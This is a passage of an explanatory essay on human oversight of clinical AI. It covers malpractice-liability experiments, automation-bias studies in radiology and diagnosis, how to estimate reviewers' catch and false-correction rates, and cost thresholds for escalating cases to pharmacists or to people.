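| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Missing a bleed that the AI had found raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points, compared with missing it without AI. When the AI missed the bleed too, the share was 50.0%, compared with 56.3% without AI. That difference could easily be chance, so the AI's miss gave the radiologist no clear protection. Participants who learned that half of the AI's alarms were false were much more lenient about the bleed but only slightly more lenient about the cancer. In Brown University's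 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until someone tells them otherwise.

For example, this could influence a radiologist who is fairly sure that an AI's flag is a false alarm. If she orders a second scan and it is clear, the patient has a worrying afternoon and somebody pays for the scan. If she dismisses the flag and is wrong, the AI's correct answer becomes evidence against her. The second scan is therefore safer for her, even when it is a poor choice for the patient. Records of overrides can strengthen this incentive because they preserve each case in which a reviewer wrongly disagreed with the system.

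The way a hospital organises the work may reduce the pressure. In a later experiment, reported in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The second reading takes time, and the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

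Other experiments concerned treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose decision to accept or reject an AI's recommendation had harmed the patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany, where court-appointed experts have much of the influence that juries have in America. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

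| AI's advice and physician's response | US public | German physicians | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | about 6.0 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups judged rejecting standard advice more harshly than accepting it. For nonstandard advice, they judged accepting and rejecting about equally, though the test could rule out only a difference of medium size or larger. These results give little support to legal scholars' worry that malpractice law would discourage physicians from following nonstandard AI advice. The average rating was above the midpoint in every condition, so even physicians who rejected standard advice did not seem plainly unreasonable.

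In the experiments, participants penalized doctors for rejecting AI advice in several situations and did not clearly penalize them for following it in any. This is a reason to expect some pressure on doctors to agree with the AI, but participants read short invented cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and argue with one another. The studies also measured how people judge doctors, so they do not show how many doctors change their decisions out of fear of a lawsuit.

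Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. A shield would make it safer for doctors to reject bad advice, but if it also protected those who accept bad advice without checking it, it would remove one reason to check. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the study on second readings, told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that he expects software companies to be better placed to protect themselves from liability.

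### The moral crumple zone

Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, while Elish pointed to the automation that had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency.

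Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers on a similar pattern in medicine. People see the operator as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". The researchers found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

The term "moral crumple zone" fits a blamed reviewer better when the organisation has made some mistakes almost certain. Suppose a pharmacist has to clear 300 renewals by noon, about 13 of them wrong. If she catches 60% of the errors, as the managers who set the quota assumed, about five wrong renewals still go out every morning with her signature and not theirs. By contrast, a radiologist who had time to study a scan and missed an obvious bleed made a real mistake, and the term does not fit.

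Such a pharmacist could argue that her employer broke its own duties under the AI Act, which requires that she have authority and support. Whether that argument would help her in a negligence case is less certain, because the Act leaves much of "necessary support" undefined.

### Whether oversight rules make people safer

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the requirement does harm, because it gives officials a reason to adopt tools they would otherwise have to reject as too unreliable, and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility for the tools' failures to front-line staff.

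This can happen only if people find a human's presence reassuring whether or not it prevents errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, by Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, reports strong evidence that they do. People feel more comfortable with AI decisions when a human is involved, partly because they assume that the human can explain the result or change it. The evidence that oversight reduces risk is much more limited. The renewal service's managers could truthfully announce that a pharmacist checks every request, but with the catch and false correction rates assumed earlier, that check would lower wrong renewals only from 43 to about 36 a day.

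Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case. Green therefore accepts that people may have a useful role.

The main reply is that oversight fails when institutions design it badly, and that they can design it better. Gaube and colleagues, a group that includes everyone who wrote the In-Mind article, distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to succeed. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also has to notice wrong outputs. In synergy, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that the person and the system do better together than either could separately. An organisation that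 knows which of these it needs can choose staff, tools and working hours to suit. For example, a pharmacist who handles only the renewals that the system refers does not have to spot a rare mistake among hundreds of correct ones, but any wrong renewals that the system does not refer will go out.

Langer and his co-authors add that oversight can have purposes besides catching errors, such as giving a patient someone to appeal to. They call the present law "at best, empirically naïve" because it requires oversight without enough attention to how people perform it.

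The reply describes what good oversight would need, but it doesn't show that any particular hospital or agency has achieved it. Both sides want oversight that has been shown to work. They differ more on what to do until then. Green would keep the tool out of use, while Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when effective oversight is impossible. Waiting does harm if the old process made more mistakes than the tool does. But in that case, an agency can defend the tool by citing the tool's error rate, without claiming that a human reviewer makes it safe.

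## How well people catch AI errors

Whether a human reviewer makes a system safer depends on the catch rate and the false correction rate. For the renewal service, we have so far assumed that a pharmacist corrects 60% of the system's errors (the catch rate) and wrongly changes 2% of its correct recommendations (the false correction rate). Researchers have measured rates of this kind, mostly by giving clinicians advice with planted mistakes and counting how many they missed. Many participants did worse than we assumed, but some did well, and most of the experiments contained far more mistakes than a working system would make.

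### Complacency in a flight simulator

The first experimental evidence of complacency came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

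After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than participants whose routine's reliability kept changing. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so people may become complacent about a routine that performs consistently, even if it performs badly.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the machine's reliability varied. This supports Parasuraman and Manzey's later account, in which other tasks draw attention away from a task that a machine appears to be handling. Dividing attention this way is reasonable as long as the machine is working.

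A pharmacist who signs renewals between phone calls is in much the same position as the busy participants. A quiet room would probably help her, but the sessions lasted only half an hour, and the mammogram studies described earlier suggest that people miss rare problems even when their whole job is to look for them.

### Wrong and missing prompts in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

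| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, gave mammograms the wrong rating more often than not when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that exaggerated the danger.

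These figures overstate what happens in a clinic. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how well they would have rated the same images without one.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only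 30 readings.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied both the cancers that a commercial AI missed and its false alarms. Ten readers from the English breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases unaided and then again with the AI six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

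Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Readers with long experience also made these errors of omission. Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second when they used the AI.

Readers did better with the AI than without it on cases where it raised a false alarm, correctly clearing 39% of them with the AI and 21% unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked as suspicious when unaided. Only two did so with the AI, even though it had placed three prompts on the images. The prompts carried low suspicion scores, from 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers. However, everyone read the cases unaided first, so some of the changes could come from seeing them a second time.

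With an AI's help, readers can find more cancers overall even if they miss more of the ones the AI overlooks. Suppose a reader finds 71% of cancers unaided. With the AI, she finds 90% of the cancers it flags and 39% of the ones it misses. She would do worse with the AI only if it missed more than 37% of all cancers. The 90% is invented, but the calculation shows why studies filled with AI errors can't measure a system's overall effect.

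Large trials in real services have found an overall benefit from AI support. Sánchez reports that in the Swedish screening trial, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, AI prompts raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. An eye-tracking study that RSNA (2025) describes found that AI support made radiologists more accurate at detecting breast cancer and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas. Patients whose cancers the AI misses may still be worse off, because a reader working alone might have found those cancers.

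### Mistakes in written advice

A language model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., NEJM AI, 2026) tested whether training protects doctors from being misled this way. The trial's 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

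Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had error-free advice on three cases. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group got about 62% of diagnoses right when the advice was wrong.

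The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. But most of their diagnoses were correct even when the advice was wrong, partly because some physicians never looked at it.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured how often clinicians accepted wrong AI recommendations and rejected correct ones. The participants were 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through an online panel. Each participant accepted or rejected an AI recommendation in each of 21 short cases, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points.

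Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or 50%. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or about 16%. Those rejections include 26 cases in which they ran out of time or recorded no answer, and without those cases the share was about 13%. After four correct recommendations in a row, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong one.

Before they learned the answers, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, on a 1-to-7 scale. Their ratings distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, but they still accepted half of the bad advice. Some may have found it plausible enough or had no better answer. The average cannot show whether any particular person noticed an error and accepted the recommendation anyway.

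Rejecting a recommendation is also easier than correcting it. Participants in the experiment did not have to supply the right diagnosis, so the 50% figure is probably higher than the catch rate as defined here, which counts only errors that the reviewer corrects.

Two smaller studies found that people with less specialist knowledge very rarely resisted wrong AI advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% of the doctors correctly disagreed when the tool was wrong. Doctors who knew more about dermatology were better at resisting wrong advice.

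In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed children's records for autism. Each clinician saw four cases, two of them with AI support. When the AI was wrong, trainees were never correct, and fully trained clinicians were correct 66.67% of the time. But the reported percentages imply only ten decisions with wrong advice, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Overall accuracy was 57.14% with the AI and 66.67% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

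### Learning from patients' outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would discover a faulty AI system by seeing what happened to their patients. In two experiments with 223 physicians in total, each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

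The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. But physicians treated 89% of the patients with the "high" label and only 56% of those with the "low" label. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group.

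The average rating for the "low" group was thus almost exactly right, but it came too late to help the patients. A typical physician withheld the drug from about 13 of the group's 30 patients. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so withholding it prevented about six or seven recoveries.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" group and 37% of the "low" group. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively, though the correct rating was zero for both.

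The physicians' own choices made the error harder to see. A physician who treats 23 of the 30 "high" patients and watches 16 of them recover seems to have good evidence that the drug works. To see that it is useless, she has to notice that about five of the seven untreated patients recovered too. Most people pay less attention to recoveries without treatment, and following the label also means they see fewer of them.

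The same problem could arise in the renewal service. If pharmacists always hold back renewals that the system marks as unsafe, they never learn how many of those patients would have been fine.

The physicians may have had good reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental, so they could reasonably assume that someone had tested it. Vinas and colleagues accept this but argue that the recovery rates should still have changed the physicians' judgement of the drug. Neither experiment included unlabelled patients, so it is unclear how much of the overestimate in the second experiment came from the AI rather than the high recovery rate.

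The effect may not be specific to AI. An earlier version of the experiment, which did not describe the labels as coming from an AI, found the same pattern among ordinary internet users. Sánchez also describes a study in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### When people resist the advice

Experts sometimes rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 images, first unaided and then with AI advice. Their average accuracy rose only from 63% to 65%. Correct advice raised it by 3% and wrong advice lowered it by 7%.

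These dermatologists mostly kept their first answers. This protected them from a lot of bad advice, but they also left many of their mistakes uncorrected after seeing the right answer. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their results differ partly because the dermatologists were specialists working on images from their own field. Answering before seeing the advice may also matter, since people may want to defend an answer they have already given.

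Under-reliance might also explain why access to GPT-4 did little to help the physicians in the trial described earlier, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher. According to Sánchez, the trial's researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, and that they wrote poor prompts. The researchers tested neither explanation, and the result was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

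Some of the best evidence that people can catch errors comes from real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect need a closer look. For a time, the tool miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with the child-welfare system, so it showed workers faulty scores. The workers could see the correct information in their own data systems, and according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, this let them take it into account and make better-informed decisions.

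No researcher had planted those errors, and the decisions concerned real children. Unlike participants in most experiments, the workers also had an independent source of the facts and were free to act on it. A pharmacist who sees only the system's summary of a blood test would have little reason to question the summary and no way to check it.

Evidence from national security is also mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military participants had better calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making, including training about AI, can reduce the risk. But military participants differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison alone cannot show that training was responsible.

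The paper also warns that automation bias is only one source of risk, because senior commanders can make poor decisions about how their forces use AI. In the Patriot shootdown, for example, testing whether the crew would question the system would not have revealed that its criteria were too broad.

### Why some errors are easier to catch

Experience helps most when it gives the reviewer an independent way to judge the case. Very experienced readers were no less likely to rate a brain scan as unremarkable when the AI raised a false alarm, and doctors who knew dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice about skin lesions. But experienced screening readers still missed many of the cancers that the AI failed to flag. An expert can examine a mark and reject it, but nothing prompts her to use her expertise when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked. Seniority also made no significant difference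 to how much dermatologists gained from AI.

Competing work is the best-supported cause of complacency, based on the flight simulator experiment. Time pressure probably matters too, but the medical studies provide little evidence about it. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations, and those with no time limit accepted 49.5%. The two groups saw different cases, so the similar rates do not show that the time limit was harmless.

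Some of the remaining differences seem to come from how hard the errors were to check. The child-welfare workers could compare a score with a family's actual history, whereas the physicians in the invented-drug study had to infer the error from dozens of outcomes. Choudhury and colleagues found that participants' trust ratings distinguished less clearly between correct and wrong advice on cases the participants considered difficult. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for later studies, because the analysis was secondary and the study had few participants.

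Reviewers' opinions about AI are a poor guide to how they will behave. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, the labels influenced physicians about equally whether their attitudes towards AI were positive or negative, and whether or not they considered the system reliable. A manager who selects sceptical pharmacists as reviewers may therefore gain very little. Changes to the task, such as showing the original blood test, look more promising.

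### How far the results apply to real work

In almost all of these experiments, the AI's error rate was unrealistically high. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 47% of the cases in Taib and colleagues', and 52% of those in Choudhury and colleagues'. The renewal system is wrong 4.3% of the time, or in about one case in 23. Reviewers who see errors this rarely have much less reason to become suspicious than those who see one in every second or third case, so they could catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers did in the experiments.

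Artificial stakes could have the opposite effect. An online participant may accept a doubtful recommendation about an invented patient that she would investigate if someone could die. It's hard to say which influence is stronger. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed far more cancers in the clinic, where the stakes were real but cancer was rare, than in the laboratory. That comparison involved no AI, but it is a reason not to assume that real responsibility offsets the difficulty of catching rare errors.

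The choice of participants and cases adds more uncertainty. Vinas and colleagues and Choudhury and colleagues recruited people online who described themselves as clinicians, and nobody checked their licences. Many of the experiments had only a few dozen participants. Sánchez points out that the evidence of benefit comes from large trials while the evidence of harm comes from small or weakly designed studies. This may be partly because researchers usually design trials to detect benefits and seldom make them large enough to detect harms.

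The AI systems in these studies are also old. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o, the model used in Qazi and colleagues' trial, with much more capable ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice because reviewers would also find those cases difficult. Researchers can't settle this by planting errors, because they have to invent mistakes that a model might make.

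Vinas and colleagues caution that most studies in which people and AI together outperform either alone used AI with low error rates. Those results may not hold for a system that performs badly on an unfamiliar group of patients. Conversely, studies with many planted errors provide only weak evidence about a system that is nearly always right.

### Estimating a catch rate

The experiments can still provide a rough starting estimate. A reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false correction rate, this means:

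*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This means the reviewer reduces errors when the system's error rate is above the break-even point, *f* / (*c* + *f*), and adds errors when it is below. The table applies this formula to two of the experiments. In the table, a catch is a correct rating after a wrong suggestion, and a false correction is an incorrect rating after a correct suggestion.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False correction rate | Break-even error rate |
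|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50.0% | 16.5% | 25% |
| Renewal service, as assumed | 60.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

If the pharmacists performed like the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, they would correct about 21 of the day's 43 errors and wrongly change about 158 of the 957 correct recommendations. The review would not be worth keeping, because it would add more errors than it removed. But the pharmacists would probably reject far fewer recommendations than those clinicians did, because they would soon learn that the system is usually right.

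Rejecting fewer recommendations lowers both the catch rate and the false correction rate. A standard model from signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much. In this model, the pharmacist rejects a recommendation if it looks wrong enough to her. How wrong the recommendations look to her follows two overlapping bell curves, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. With a catch rate of 50% and a false correction rate of 16.5%, the centres of the curves are about one standard deviation apart.

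If the pharmacist rejects more cautiously, so that she wrongly changes only 2% of correct recommendations, her catch rate in this model falls to about 14%. She then corrects six errors a day and adds 19. To catch the assumed 60% of errors at that 2% rate, she would need to be much better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, with the curves about 2.3 standard deviations apart. This may be realistic if she has the full record and a clear list of safety rules, but it would be optimistic if she has only the system's summary and a few seconds.

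The service therefore has to measure its own catch and false correction rates, and counting overrides is not enough. A pharmacist with a catch rate of 60% and a false correction rate of 2% changes about 45 recommendations a day, and one with rates of 14% and 4% changes about 44. Only the first removes more errors than she adds.

To tell these pharmacists apart, the service needs cases with known answers. It can have an independent expert carefully review a random sample, or it can plant realistic errors among ordinary requests, as long as someone stops those orders before they reach a patient. The planted errors should be rare, because a sudden run of obvious mistakes would put the pharmacists on alert. They should also include omissions, such as a dangerous interaction that the system fails to flag.

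A small test gives only a rough estimate. If pharmacists catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. The false correction rate needs even more precision because it applies to many more cases. Raising it by one percentage point adds nearly ten wrong orders a day, whereas raising the catch rate by one point prevents fewer than one every two days.

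Suppose an independent expert checks 1,000 correct recommendations and finds that pharmacists wrongly changed 20 of them. The false correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.9%, or 11 to 28 new errors a day. Since a 60% catch rate removes about 26 errors a day, even a sample of 1,000 would leave some doubt about whether the review does more good than harm.

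## Deciding which cases go to a human

Once a service has measured its reviewers' catch rate and false correction rate, it can work out which cases they should review. A review is worth doing if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the harm it causes and the time it takes.

### The cost threshold

The simplest version of the rule assumes a perfect reviewer. Let *p* be the probability that the system's recommendation is correct, and suppose that a review costs *r* times as much as an error. If the recommendation goes through unreviewed, the expected cost is 1 − *p* errors. If it goes to the reviewer, the cost is *r* and no error remains. The system should therefore escalate when *r* is less than 1 − *p*, which is the same as:

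*p* < 1 − *r*

For example, if a pharmacist's review costs £2 and a wrong renewal does £100 of harm on average, *r* is 1/50 and the escalation threshold is 98%.

Research on systems that decline to answer goes back to work by Chow in 1970, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the confidence threshold for escalation by language models and proves that, if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, no other threshold has a lower expected loss.

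Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Let *d* be the catch rate (written *c* in the previous section) and *f* the false correction rate. A review removes an error with probability (1 − *p*) × *d* and adds one with probability *p* × *f*. It is worth its cost when:

(1 − *p*)*d* − *pf* > *r*

Solving for *p* gives the escalation threshold:

*p* < (*d* − *r*) / (*d* + *f*)

With a perfect reviewer, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0, so the threshold is 1 − *r* again. If reviews cost nothing, the formula gives the break-even point from the previous section. If *r* exceeds *d*, a review costs more than the reviewer could save even on a case that is certainly wrong, so no case is worth sending.

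A reviewer could also decide each case without seeing the recommendation. Suppose she chooses between renewing and refusing, and is right with probability *q* whatever the system recommended. Her catch rate is then *q*, her false correction rate is 1 − *q*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *r*. Shaikh (2026) derives this version in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one. If each decision costs £2, a pharmacist who is right 98% of the time should take every case below 96%. If each decision takes her twice as long and costs £4, the threshold falls to 94%.

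### Working it out for the renewal service

Suppose the renewal service has replaced the system used in the earlier examples. The new system handles 1,000 requests a day in three confidence bands: 700 at 99.5%, 200 at 95% and 100 at 75%. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy in each band. Without review, it gets an average of 38.5 renewals a day wrong.

The pharmacists now see the original blood results. They still catch 60% of errors, but their false correction rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. A review still costs one-fiftieth as much as an error. The threshold is (0.60 − 0.02) / (0.60 + 0.01), or about 95.1%, so the service should send the lower two bands to a pharmacist.

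| Confidence | Requests | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net reduction | Cost of reviews, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 700 | 3.5 | 2.10 | 6.97 | −4.87 | 14 |
| 95% | 200 | 10.0 | 6.00 | 1.90 | 4.10 | 4 |
| 75% | 100 | 25.0 | 15.00 | 0.75 | 14.25 | 2 |

In the top band, review does harm even without counting the pharmacists' time. There are so few errors that pharmacists make more than three wrong changes for every right one. The next table compares the managers' options.

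| What pharmacists review | Reviews a day | Errors left | Errors left plus cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| The 75% band | 100 | 24.3 | 26.3 |
| The 75% and 95% bands | 300 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 25.0 | 45.0 |

Reviewing every case leaves about 25 errors a day, five more than reviewing only the lower two bands, and takes more than three times as many reviews.

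Reviewing the middle band is barely worthwhile, because it triples the number of reviews to prevent about four errors. If the false correction rate were still 2%, the threshold would be 93.5% and the middle band would stay with the system. Managers who are short of pharmacists would lose little by leaving the middle band out of review.

The formula gives fewer cases worth sending when pharmacists catch a smaller share of errors, although a manager worried about missed errors may want to send more. At a catch rate of 30%, the threshold falls to about 90%, and only the lowest band qualifies. About 32 errors a day would still get through, so the better remedy for missed errors is to improve the review.

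A perfect reviewer would have a threshold of 98% and see the same 300 cases as the pharmacists who catch 60% of errors, but only 3.5 errors would remain instead of about 20. In this example, review quality matters much more than the exact threshold.

### What the rule assumes

The formula treats *p* as the real probability of being correct, so the system has to be calibrated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises costs. An overconfident system escalates too few cases, and an underconfident one escalates too many.

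An average can also hide the worst errors. Suppose 15 of the 700 requests in the top band come from a hospital whose records the system misreads, and it gets only 80% of those right. The three wrong renewals a day would be nearly all of the band's 3.5 errors, and no pharmacist would see them, because the system gives each a confidence of 99.5%. Shaikh calls such "confidently wrong" predictions the binding failure mode, and argues that improving calibration helps more than refining the rule for handing cases over. The service should therefore check calibration separately for each hospital and type of drug.

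The formula also assumes the same catch rate at every level of confidence. Errors in a high-confidence band may be harder to notice, since they occur in cases that the system usually gets right. If pharmacists caught only half of the errors in the 95% band, the cases in that band would no longer be worth sending to them. A service with enough data can measure both rates in each band and apply the formula separately to each.

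Finally, the formula treats every error as equally harmful. A wrong renewal of methotrexate, which can kill at the wrong dose, might do ten times the average harm. That lowers *r* to 1/500 and raises the threshold to 98%, but the top band still would not go to a human. Lowering *r* further cannot raise the threshold above 98.4%, because beyond that point these pharmacists add more errors than they remove.

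The threshold changes if wrongly holding a prescription is less harmful than wrongly renewing it, so a single threshold would not suit every drug. Patients usually take methotrexate once a week, so a day's delay may matter little. If a wrong hold does a twentieth of the harm of a wrong renewal, the service can divide *f* by 20. The threshold then becomes 99.6%, and every methotrexate request is worth reviewing.

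### Cases where review cannot change the outcome

A reviewer may know something the system doesn't without changing the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person has value only if her opinion could move the estimate across a threshold that changes the action. Suppose a hospital treats a condition only when its probability is above 83%. The AI estimates 20%, a radiologist disagrees, and combining their views gives 60%. The radiologist has greatly improved the estimate, but the hospital still does not treat.

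To see how often this happens, Shah and colleagues paired an AI with five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist, they took the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most, and varied how much each kind of correct decision was worth.

| Value of correct decisions | Probability needed to act | Strongest disagreements with no value for the decision |
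|---|---|---|
| Acting and not acting count equally | 50% | 11.2% |
| Acting counts five times as much | 17% | 28.3% |
| Not acting counts five times as much | 83% | 97.4% |

The AI, the radiologists and the images were the same throughout. Depending on the costs, sending people the cases where they disagree most with the system can therefore waste nearly all of their time.

Shah and colleagues also tested ways to allocate a limited number of reviews. They scored each case by predicting what the radiologist might say and whether it would change the action. Choosing cases by this score worked better than choosing those closest to the decision threshold when radiologists' opinions often crossed the threshold, and about as well when they rarely did. Choosing the closest cases is therefore a reasonable default for a service that cannot predict its reviewers' answers.

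In this analysis, a formula combines the two opinions and picks the action. A radiologist with authority can act on her own opinion alone, so her review could change the outcome even in a case where it has no value under the formula. Whether the patient benefits depends on how often she is right in such cases.

### Language models that decide when to escalate

Many services now let a language model decide whether to act on its own answer or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this decision. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred.

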